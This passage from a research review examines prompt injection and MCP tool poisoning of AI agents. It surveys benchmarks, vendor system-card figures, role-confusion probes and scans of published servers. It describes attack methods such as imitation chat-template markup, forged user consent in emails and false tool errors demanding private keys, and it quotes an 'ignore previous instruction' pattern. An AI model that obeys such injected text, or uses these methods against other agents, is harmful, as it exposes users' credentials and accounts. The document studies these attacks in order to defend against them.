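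The researchers suggest that models with explicit role markers are more exposed to the attack. They point to Grok-2, whose template separates roles only lightly and whose attack success rate rose by just 1.2 percentage points on InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, however, its rate rose by 13.2 points, close to the 16.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick, so template design can explain only part of the difference.

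The attack often disrupts the user's own task, which may alert the user. Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of users' tasks when the attack was in plain text but only 35.0% when it used markup. GLM-4.5's completion rate fell much less, from 78.4% to 67.9%, so its users would have had less reason to suspect an attack.

### Markup borrowed from another model

An attacker who plants text on a web page may not know which model will read it, so Chang and colleagues also attacked each model with other models' templates. These usually worked less well than the model's own template, and on InjecAgent they often did worse than plain text. For Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate was 50.1% with plain text and between 14.0% and 40.5% with borrowed templates. On AgentDojo, a borrowed template raised the success rate more often than it lowered it. Borrowed templates tended to work best when they closely resembled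 the model's own.

The researchers also tried open models' templates on three closed models, whose templates are secret. On AgentDojo, the gpt-oss template raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and the Grok-2 template raised the rate against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, all seven templates raised the rate on InjecAgent, but five of them lowered it on AgentDojo. Chang and colleagues describe the attack as strongly transferable, which fits the GPT-4o and Grok-3 results better than the Gemini results. An attacker can also put several templates into one text, which succeeded more often than plain text on all three open models the researchers tried.

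Borrowed templates also worked, which indicates that the attack does not rely entirely on reserved tokens, since one company's markers are normally ordinary text to another company's model. The attack also kept working after the researchers randomly altered a tenth of the characters in the markup. A host that removes only its own model's exact markers from tool results would therefore miss many imitations. All nine models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

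### Attacks at each stage of tool use

Chang and colleagues studied only tool results. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested attacks through tool descriptions, arguments and results on the same ten models. They released the benchmark in October 2025 and later presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They collected 304 working tools from public MCP servers, wrote 65 user tasks and altered the tools to create 405 malicious ones. The agents ran the tools through MCP and could also work with files and programs on a test computer. The researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded by examining the computer afterwards, for instance to see whether a file had changed.

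Their 12 attack types cover three stages. While the agent is planning, the attacker uses a tool's name or description. When the agent calls a tool, the attacker can use the tool's schema to request information the tool doesn't need. This attack had the highest average success rate, 76.5%, but in the published example the attacker requests only the name of the language model, which an agent may see little reason to keep secret.

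The remaining three types of attack work through the tool's response. In user impersonation, the attacker's tool returns a message in which the supposed user says the earlier task is finished and a more urgent one has come up. In a false error, the tool reports that it can deliver a result only if the agent follows certain instructions. In retrieval injection, a legitimate tool returns a document that contains the attacker's text.

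| Attack | Average, ten models | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the description | 20.2% | 48.9% | 66.9% | 18.4% | 2.6% |
| User impersonation in the result | 45.7% | 0.3% | 46.9% | 65.6% | 91.8% |
| False error in the result | 39.2% | 1.3% | 65.9% | 85.3% | 64.9% |
| Retrieval injection | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Description plus user impersonation | 56.1% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 95.4% |
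| Description plus false error | 52.9% | 49.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% | 95.4% |

Debenedetti and colleagues had already tested messages from a supposed user in 2024, so Zhang and colleagues' presentation of user impersonation as their own contribution is unconvincing. Zhang and colleagues' claim that MCP introduced user impersonation and false errors as attacks is also unconvincing, because a tool can return a false message under any protocol.

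GPT-5 almost never obeyed the attacker's tool when the tool impersonated the user or reported a false error, but retrieval injection succeeded 30% of the time. Every rate for retrieval injection is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 tests per model, so GPT-5's 30% is probably six cases. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that GPT-5 did not resist every kind of malicious tool result.

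The researchers conclude that combined attacks are stronger than their parts. On average, that is true of the two combinations in the table, which put the attacker's instruction in both the tool description and the result. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the description alone succeeded 52.5% of the time and the false error alone 19.0%, but together they reached 76.4%. The other five combinations succeeded less often than the most damaging attack they contained. In four of them, the agent receives the false result only if a similar name or an advertising phrase first leads it to choose the attacker's tool over a legitimate one. The success rate of user impersonation fell from 45.7% to 32.4% when it depended on such a choice.

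### Why a false error is hard to dismiss

A user message does not belong in a tool result, so a model that distinguishes between roles can reject it without considering what it asks for. But a tool is supposed to return an error message when something goes wrong.

A tool is the natural authority on how to use it. If a booking service reports that it needs a date in a different format, the agent should reformat the date, since neither the user nor the developer is likely to know better. This authority covers only the tool's own operation, but an attacker exploits it to give instructions about a private file or an unrelated program.

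A false error also leaves the user's request unfinished, so following it looks like a way to complete the task. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to abandon the user. Treating tool results only as information is of limited help, because "this tool needs a key" is information, though false. The model can work out the harmful step from it, as the agent did when Kosman's calculator falsely reported that it needed a private key. To resist, the model has to judge whether a calculation could really require a key and whether the user would agree to hand one over.

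Zhang and colleagues' results partly fit this account. User impersonation worked better on average, but false errors worked better against Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and, by one percentage point, GPT-5. User impersonation worked better against GPT-4o-mini and all the Llama and Qwen models. The pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers used one wording for each attack.

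The false error was also rather crude, since it was a demand for strict obedience to an instruction unrelated to the tool, such as ending a particular program on the computer. The 1.3% rate for GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a requirement that suited the tool.

### What developers report about newer models

Much of the evidence on 2026 models comes from safety tests that their developers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in internal tests, up from 96.23%, which means that failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so part of the improvement may reflect familiarity with GPT-Red's methods.

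OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models had scored almost perfectly on them. One covered connectors, which link a model to outside services. VentureBeat, a technology news site, had noted that the GPT-5.5 card addressed prompt injection only by testing known attacks on connectors. The GPT-5.6 card offered more, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed directly into the chat.

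An outside test of GPT-6 Astra used 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from its red-teaming competitions between January and April 2026. Participants in these competitions try to make models misbehave. The attacks cover coding, tool use and operating a computer, with aims such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tested version of Astra had its safeguards on.

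Anthropic uses a Gray Swan benchmark too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results published with Claude Opus 5 in July. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, against which an attacker had a 16.5% chance within 15 attempts.

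GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two companies must have used different attacks or settings. That difference could explain part of the gap between Anthropic's Opus 5 (2.0%) and OpenAI's Astra (8.5%), so those two figures don't establish which model did better.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) simplifies this to "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The card's summary also warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Good injection scores therefore don't guarantee greater caution towards malicious text in general.

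### One attempt or many, fixed or adaptive

A rate for one attempt and a rate for many attempts measure different things, and headlines often give only one of them. The figures below come from several tests, so only those in the same row are comparable.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63.0% within 100 |
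| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and also show how risk accumulates over repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, that chance would be 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100. The reported rates are lower, especially after 100 attempts, probably because the scenarios differ. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, so extra attempts add less and less. An agent working in one of the weak scenarios faces a much higher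 risk than the average.

Attackers often get repeated attempts. Someone who controls a popular web page can reach a new agent with each visit. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attack on a page that 10,000 similar agents read would still deceive about 20 of them.

An adaptive attacker sees how the model responds and changes the text. A fixed test, even one with repeated attempts, replays attacks written earlier, perhaps against a different model. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. The Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card are a fixed set collected months before Astra's release. Their writers could not study Astra, so the 8.5% rate could underestimate what they would achieve now.

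Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests of coding, computer use and browsing against adaptive attackers. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against the coding agent failed, even without additional safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, and 57.1% with safeguards. A company that saw only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model control a desktop.

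Safeguards outside the model can also make attacks much less likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat, browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned on succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, so a developer who runs the same model in another host may not have the same protection.

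### Recent results and standing descriptions

A malicious server can tailor a tool result to the arguments it has just received, whereas whoever writes a tool description has to anticipate what the user will ask.

Whether an attack works better through a tool's description or its results seems to depend on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was far more likely to follow instructions in a description than to follow a false message from the attacker's tool, and GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled GPT-5, while the Llama and Qwen models were far more vulnerable to results.

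One possible explanation is that weaker models lose track of an instruction in a list of tools but readily follow whatever they have just read. Models that have learned to ignore instructions in tool results may still follow them in descriptions, which often reach the model among the developer's instructions. However, the experiment did not test the channels under the same conditions. In the description tests, the agents also had honest tools for the user's task, but in the tests of user impersonation and false errors they had only the attacker's tool. The malicious descriptions also gave neither a trigger nor a reason, and Wang and colleagues had found that descriptions with such instructions hardly ever worked.

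The channels also differ in how long the injected text lasts. A malicious result can affect later steps as long as the host keeps it in the conversation. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it could include an instruction to wait for a later task that provides the right tools, a possibility AgentDojo did not cover. After the user starts a new conversation, the attacker normally has to get the agent to retrieve the text again.

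A host that loads all tool descriptions at the start puts the poisoned one into every new conversation until someone removes the server. The attacker gets another chance with each request, including requests unrelated to the tool. The developers' figures for 15 attempts come from repeating one scenario, so they do not measure the risk from a single description that stays in place through weeks of different tasks.

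## Why models accept the claim

When an agent obeys a tool result signed by "the user", it may have mistaken the text for the user's own, despite the label that marks it as tool output. Or it may have correctly identified the text as tool output and obeyed anyway. Both mistakes produce the same behavior but need different remedies. The first calls for clearer signals about where text came from, and the second for better training in how to use that information.

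### Moving instructions between roles

Researchers can test whether a model respects roles by putting conflicting instructions in two of them. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with six models from 2024 and simple formatting rules. In one case, the system message required at least ten sentences and the user asked for a blog post of fewer than five. The study combined 100 tasks with six kinds of conflict and put each rule in each role, which made 1,200 test cases.

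Given only one rule, the models complied between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time. When the system and user messages gave conflicting rules, the models followed the system message's rule 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average. Each rule appeared in the system message as often as in the user's message, so a model that ignored roles and went by its own preferences would have followed the system message about half the time at most. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came fairly close to half, but Qwen2.5-7B was far below it, so it must often have followed the user's message or satisfied neither rule. The models did have strong preferences. All six favoured lowercase over capitals, for example, whichever role asked for it.

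These conflicts are mild. Letting the user decide the length of a blog post does little harm, and a model may treat a request for a private file differently. Geng and colleagues also tested only the system and user roles, without tools.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2025) examines what models learn from training against prompt injection. A model trained this way might learn to tell roles apart, or it might just learn to recognise suspicious sentences. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish between the two, because the suspicious sentence always appears in the less trusted role.

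The researchers therefore put the same sentence in both the system and user roles. They trained GPT-3.5 on data built with a published method for teaching an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, such as specific investment advice, and an added sentence told it to ignore that restriction. The added sentence should have no effect in the user's message, but it could reasonably lift the restriction when it appears in the system prompt, because both then come from the same source.

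| Where the added sentence appeared | Refusals before training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 100% | 99.8% |
| System prompt | 74% | 99.2% |

A conventional test would have covered only the user's message and found almost perfect resistance. The system prompt results show that the trained model refused almost regardless of who had written the sentence and was less sensitive to roles than before training. The test used 50 prompts and one older model, so it shows that training can have this effect, but not that it usually does.

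In further experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on harmless examples, so that it couldn't memorise attack phrases. The model learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, and its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. After they added swapped examples to the training data, it relied on position instead, giving special weight to whatever came nearest the start. Putting harmless general sentences before the real instruction cut the model's success on one test from 100% to below 50%. Inserting empty tokens also weakened the instruction's effect, so distance from the start mattered even when the added material had no meaning.

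The position shortcut could matter for tool descriptions, which often come early in the context. If a large modern model also treated an early position as a sign of authority, a poisoned description would gain authority without imitating anyone. This is a conjecture, since Wang and colleagues did not test tool descriptions.

### How a role probe works

Behavioural tests show that a label had too little influence, but not whether the model misjudged the source or disregarded it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to settle this by measuring what happens inside the model as it reads. Their instrument, the role probe, is a small classifier that estimates which role the model associates with each token. They built a separate set of probes for each model in four steps:

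1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. This produced about 1,250 sequences.
2. They ran the model on every sequence and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each of its layers. They kept the activations for the text and discarded those for the tags.
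3. They trained a linear classifier to identify the role from the activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each role and converts these sums into probabilities that add up to one.
4. They applied the trained classifier to real conversations, which it had never seen.

The third step works because the wording is identical in all five versions of a passage. The classifier can therefore learn only how the tags change the activations, not that questions usually come from users or that tools usually return data. The researchers also added filler text so that the classifier couldn't identify a role by its usual distance from the start.

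Userness is *P*(user | *h*), the probability that the probe assigns to the user role given a token's activations *h*. The researchers average it over the tokens in a passage. They define Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness the same way.

Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the user's text averaged 74% Userness and the assistant's text 96% Assistantness. With all the tags removed, the figures were 75% and 92%, even though probes trained only on the effect of tags should have had little left to detect. The researchers conclude that being tagged as the user and sounding like the user produce much the same internal signal. They call the resulting error role confusion, in which a model internally treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, whatever its label.

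### User-style text with a tool's label

In an injection, the text's style doesn't match the role its label gives. To reproduce this mismatch, the researchers wrapped each of 200 conversations between people and chatbots entirely in tool tags and measured the Userness of the parts that people had written.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
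| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags had some influence on the result, but much less than the style. Userness fell by 3 to 12 percentage points, and it would have fallen to nearly zero if the tags had determined the result.

Tool results rarely contain a whole conversation, however. In a separate test on gpt-oss-20b, the researchers hid a fake user command in each of 100 web pages. The command averaged 51.1% Userness and 32.5% Toolness, so the model still associated it more with the user than with the tool, but confused the two less than in the table.

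### One command in 212 framings

Ye and colleagues then tested whether Userness predicts obedience. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-20b a command-line tool and a folder containing a file of fake credentials, and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command to find the file and upload it. The researchers wrote 212 framings for this same command. Some stated in plain words that the text came from the user, a tool or another source. Others imitated the role markup of various chat models, and 30 indicated no role.

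In 1,000 attacks with randomly chosen framings, the researchers measured the Userness of each command, excluding the framing, before the agent responded. The agent obeyed 2% of the commands in the lowest-Userness group and 70% in the highest. Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

Userness predicted success even among framings that claimed the same role, so the result does not just show that claiming to be the user works. The researchers tested this with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, that accounted for the role each framing claimed. The fitted coefficient for Userness was 6.01, so for framings with the same claimed role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. The probe therefore picked up differences between framings that the claimed role does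 not explain.

The finding may explain why Debenedetti and colleagues' "important message" and Chang and colleagues' imitation markup worked, although neither changed the real label. Ye and colleagues also found that text written in the style of a model's own reasoning could get several models to comply with requests they otherwise refused. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers reworded the same argument in ordinary prose.

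### What the probes leave open

The attack experiment used only gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model that is unusually susceptible to injection. In another of the researchers' tests, ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time against this model and at most 2% of the time against the others. The relation between Userness and obedience might be much weaker in models that resist injection well. The largest model the researchers probed has 120 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work.

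A linear probe also detects only information that a weighted sum of activations can extract. A model might represent the true source in a more complicated form, or mainly in the activations for the tags, which the researchers left out. It could then use that information when deciding what to do, even though the probe classifies the text as user-like.

It is also uncertain what Userness measures. User tags indicate who wrote the text, but also that it probably contains a request the model should answer. A probe trained on the effect of those tags may detect both. High Userness in a tool result might then mean that the model represents the text as a request addressed to it, rather than as something the user wrote. Such a model would not be wrong about the source, but it might still obey too readily. The researchers describe the two signals as the same only up to overlapping linear projections,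 which is consistent with this interpretation.

Ye and colleagues' results are good evidence that wording affects obedience and that Userness tracks much of the effect, but they don't establish that Userness causes it. Changing the framing changed both Userness and the success rate. The framing could have raised the success rate in some other way, for instance by making the command stand out from the page, and raised Userness as a side effect. A more direct test would leave the text alone, alter the activations along the direction that the probe found, and see whether the agent's behaviour changed. Ye and colleagues do not report such a test.

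The main limitation for tool poisoning is that the probes never measured a tool description. If the description of an addition tool falsely claims that a compliance rule requires a private file, that claim doesn't sound like a user. It also doesn't have a tool's label, so a model that read the label perfectly would still give the description too much authority, and role confusion isn't needed to explain that mistake.

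A false error message, such as the one from Kosman's calculator, comes from a tool and reads like tool output, so a model could identify its source correctly and still believe it. Role confusion therefore explains impersonation of the user better than it explains impersonation of a tool's manual.

Ye and colleagues also removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% Systemness, while the real system prompt scored only 5%. This fits the position shortcut that Wang and colleagues found, which would favour any tool description loaded early. But the probe had no separate category for developer messages, where gpt-oss models receive their tool descriptions.

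The researchers also tested 160 of the conflicts devised by Geng and colleagues. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted whether the user's instruction would override the system's, with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length scored 0.59. Internal confusion about roles thus seems to be part of the reason for those failures, but a score of 0.74 leaves much unexplained.

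### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

Some models do resist, and researchers disagree about how. Ye and colleagues build on work by Wang and colleagues to distinguish two mechanisms. In role perception, the model recognises that a command is in a tool result and ignores it, however it is worded. In attack memorisation, the model recognises a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to upload a file of credentials. Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models rely on memorisation, citing their own probes and reports from other researchers that persistent human attackers reach success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

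A model that recognises where text comes from should withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas one that recognises familiar attacks needs new training for each new kind. The second model must also be suspicious of honest users, because if it refuses every upload of a configuration file, it will refuse when the user wants one.

Some evidence suggests that models consider the source of an instruction. GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to roles before its additional training than after it. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o remarked that its instructions conflicted in only 12% of cases. When it did, it followed the user's rule alone just 0.7% of the time, which they attribute to training on an instruction hierarchy, but it satisfied neither rule about half the time.

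A model can also resist by checking whether an action serves the user's request, a possibility that Ye and colleagues omit when they argue that resistance must come from perception or memorisation. If the user asked only for a sum, the model can refuse to read a private file without working out who wrote the instruction or having seen a similar attack. Ye and colleagues also probed only four open models, so their results cannot show how the most resistant models work.

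Attack success rates were low in 2026, below 2% for the newest Claude models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but they do not show why the attacks failed. The attacks used texts written in advance, many of them similar to published ones. A model could score close to zero by recognising the source of the text, by having memorised the pattern, or by judging the action on its merits. Claude Opus 4.8 often named the poisoned description when it refused, which shows that it had noticed something wrong but not how it detected the attack.

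Applying Wang and colleagues' design to current models could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would put the same request once in a tool result and once in the user's message. A model that relied on the source would carry out the user's request and ignore the tool's, while a model that relied on familiar patterns would tend to refuse both. Shaikh and Montaruli sent every attack through the malicious server, so their data don't allow this comparison.

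*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested prepared and adaptive attacks on an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user asked only for a task such as summarising the inbox, and an attack counted as successful if the assistant sent an email. Prepared emails with a false claim of authorisation succeeded 0.67% of the time. In the adaptive attacks, a second model rewrote these emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, with up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. At least one attempt succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

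The successful emails often contained a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. In one case, the assistant had identified the original email as a prompt injection, but after reading the forged message, it said that the user had "explicitly stated" her consent. Another version used only arguments, such as the harm that might result from not replying, and was supposed to avoid invented quotations. It rarely worked against Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that much of the first version's success came from the words attributed to the user.

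The jump from 0.67% to 96.7% shows that a low score on prepared attacks can guarantee little. It does not prove that the assistant had merely memorised old attacks, because the rewritten emails contained better false evidence as well as new wording. Even a human assistant who knew exactly which colleague had sent an email might believe a message from the boss quoted below it. The setting also favoured the attacker. The rewriting model had access to the assistant's system prompt, which instructed the assistant to send emails without asking when that seemed appropriate. Many of the emails the assistant sent would have been routine confirmations, which are much less alarming than uploading credentials.

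The gap between coding and computer use, already seen with Opus 4.6, is also hard to interpret. According to manveerc's newsletter article *The Prompt Injection Problem*, Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 reports attack success rates of 0% in coding and 8% for single attempts in computer use, even with safeguards. A general ability to identify sources should work in both settings, but sources may be harder to tell apart on a computer screen, where text from many authors appears in one image.

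Some attacks would still work even if models separated instructions from data perfectly. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) describes attacks in which an agent acts on false data without receiving any injected instruction. The paper reports that these attacks could make browsing agents click where the attacker wanted and make coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, run the attacker's code. A test that counts only obedience to injected commands would miss these attacks.

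### When an honest claim and a false one look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some of these errors are unavoidable. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether information should be passed on depends on the norms of the situation: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. For example, a patient's test results can properly go to a specialist but not to an employer.

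The two researchers apply the same questions to an agent's actions. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Whether the approval is real matters more than whether the email contains an instruction. An agent that accepts all such statements can be deceived by anyone who writes one, but ignoring them all would mean ignoring real approvals too.

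Suppose an action is appropriate in one situation and inappropriate in another, where an attacker has arranged for the agent to see exactly the same information. The agent can't tell the situations apart, so it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It wrongly acts in the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses in the honest case with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same choice given the same information is certain to be wrong in one of the two situations.

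An honest version and a malicious version of the website-publishing tool that asks for a configuration file containing passwords could have identical descriptions. If the agent hands over the file with probability *p* = 30%, the attacker succeeds in 30% of the malicious cases, and the agent wrongly withholds the file in 70% of the honest ones. Better training can change *p* but cannot reduce the sum of the two error rates.

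The mathematics is simple, but the conclusion depends on its assumptions. The agent must decide entirely from what it observes, including its memory, the tools' output and the results of any checks. The attacker must be able to produce the matching information using only what the attacker controls, without contradicting anything the agent has verified. The proof also assumes that someone has already settled which action is appropriate. Most importantly, there must be two situations that look identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that every deployment contains such a pair. Their title includes "May" because they only forecast that these pairs will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

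The poisoned adder probably does not meet these conditions. An honest adder doesn't need a private file, so an agent can always refuse to provide one without losing anything. A tool result that imitates a user message from the current conversation doesn't meet them either, because real user messages and tool results arrive with different labels. A model that confuses them has failed to use information it was given. Role confusion and the impossibility argument therefore explain different failures, and better models could eliminate only those due to role confusion.

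Some of the failures in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own experiments also look avoidable. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B sent an email 54.0% of the time if the incoming message falsely claimed authorisation, and 49.8% of the time if it merely said that a reply would be welcome. The false claim added about four percentage points, so most of the unauthorised emails resulted from the model misunderstanding the user's request, which was in its context.

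Clearer information from the user helped considerably in another test. A colleague's email made two requests, one that the assistant was allowed to carry out and one that would have required writing to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

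The argument also allows for checks outside the model. An agent can ask the user, look up the approval in the company's records or require a cryptographic signature that proves who sent a message. If a reliable check returns different results in the two situations, they no longer look the same and the proof doesn't apply to them. However, each check covers only some claims, and asking the user takes time and attention.

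The proof also leaves out how often each situation occurs and how much harm each error does. Refusing to send passwords until the user confirms may delay an honest user by a minute, while sending them to a thief could do far more harm. A developer can therefore accept many unnecessary refusals for dangerous actions but very few for harmless ones. In the website publisher case, the agent could ask the user whether the tool needs the file before continuing, provided the user has some way of knowing.

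## What surveys and incidents show about published servers

The experiments measure what happens once malicious text has reached a model. How often attacks succeed outside the laboratory depends on how many published servers contain such text, how many people install those servers, and how many agents then follow the text. Most public statistics cover only the published servers, and many count something other than poisoned text.

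### OX Security's 22%

OX Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026 for its report *Plug and Pray*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the components came from four ecosystems: npm and PyPI (public package collections for JavaScript and Python), MCP servers, and agent skills (written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). OX found prompt injection and tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers.

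That is 22% of the servers OX had flagged, not of all MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many servers OX flagged or how many of the 542,207 components were MCP servers, so readers can't calculate an overall rate from its figures. If OX had flagged one server in a hundred, for example, only about one in 450 of all servers would have contained injection or poisoning.

OX found code that runs during installation or import in 16% of flagged MCP servers. Such code and injection or poisoning together account for at most 38% of flagged servers, so most must have been flagged for other reasons. Among flagged skills, 26% contained injection or poisoning and none ran code at installation. Skills consist largely of text, so text is the obvious means of attack.

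OX also reported that 82% of servers were malicious in their first observed version. This can only mean 82% of the servers it judged malicious, since otherwise four in five MCP servers would be malicious. The article gives no base for its figure of 67% for servers running on infrastructure that the publisher controls. Outsiders can't verify what code runs on such a machine, but they can read the tool descriptions, because the server has to send them to every client. A malicious server could still send different descriptions to different clients.

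OX sells security products and gains business when companies worry about their agents. Its chief executive, Neatsun Ziv, used the findings to call for "a new model for software trust". Earlier, in April 2026, the company announced a "critical, systemic" flaw in MCP that could affect up to 200,000 instances, and Anthropic dismissed it as expected behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. None of this makes the 22% wrong, but the figure is weak evidence of how common poisoning is because the magazine's account of *Plug and Pray* describes neither the detection method nor any manual check.

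### Three searches for poisoned descriptions

Academic researchers have published their methods in more detail, and their results differ widely. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined open-source servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected servers from six registries, the public directories where users find them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covered every entry in the official MCP registry as of August 2026.

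| Survey | Servers | Search for poisoned text | Manual check of matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | Scanner made for MCP | None mentioned in the abstract | 5.5% labelled as tool poisoning |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 collected, about 31,000 entries with readable tools | Lists of suspicious phrases and tags | Yes | 18 suspicious, none identified as a real attack |
| Kraishan | 21,643 listed, 14,353 with source code | Four text patterns | No matches to check | 0 |

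The 5.5% in Hasan and colleagues' 2025 abstract amounts to about 104 servers. Software labeled these servers, so the figure may not equal the number of attacks. The team has since revised the paper, most recently in April 2026.

Li and Gao's 18 cases matched a filter for variants of "ignore previous instruction" and for tags that demand attention. Most were proofs of concept, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five came from developers who apparently meant no harm but had told the model to use another tool. One of these five, a server for reading email, used an "Important" tag to tell the model to remove a message from the inbox with a second tool. Li and Gao considered this risky because Cursor could confuse two tools with the same name on different servers.

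The 18 were less rare than the two researchers' total of 67,057 servers suggests. The researchers searched descriptions only in the four registries that link to code hosted elsewhere. Judging by the rates they report, they could extract tools from about 31,000 entries, some of them duplicates.

Kraishan's patterns covered orders to override earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read credential files before acting, as well as emphatic tags followed by commands. No server matched any of these patterns. Kraishan calculates, at 95% confidence, that such overt poisoning affects at most 0.027% of servers, or about four of the 14,353.

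This limit is probably too low. The scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions, but it had recovered definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Applying Kraishan's formula to those repositories gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. The scanner also skipped test and demonstration files, which may have excluded teaching examples like those Li and Gao found. It would also miss requests for data written in ordinary business language, like some of the most effective texts in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment.

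Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand across the seven other types of weakness, and only 56% were correct. For command injection, a programming error that lets outsiders run commands, 7 of 42 were correct. The scanner flagged no tool poisoning, so there is no such figure for it.

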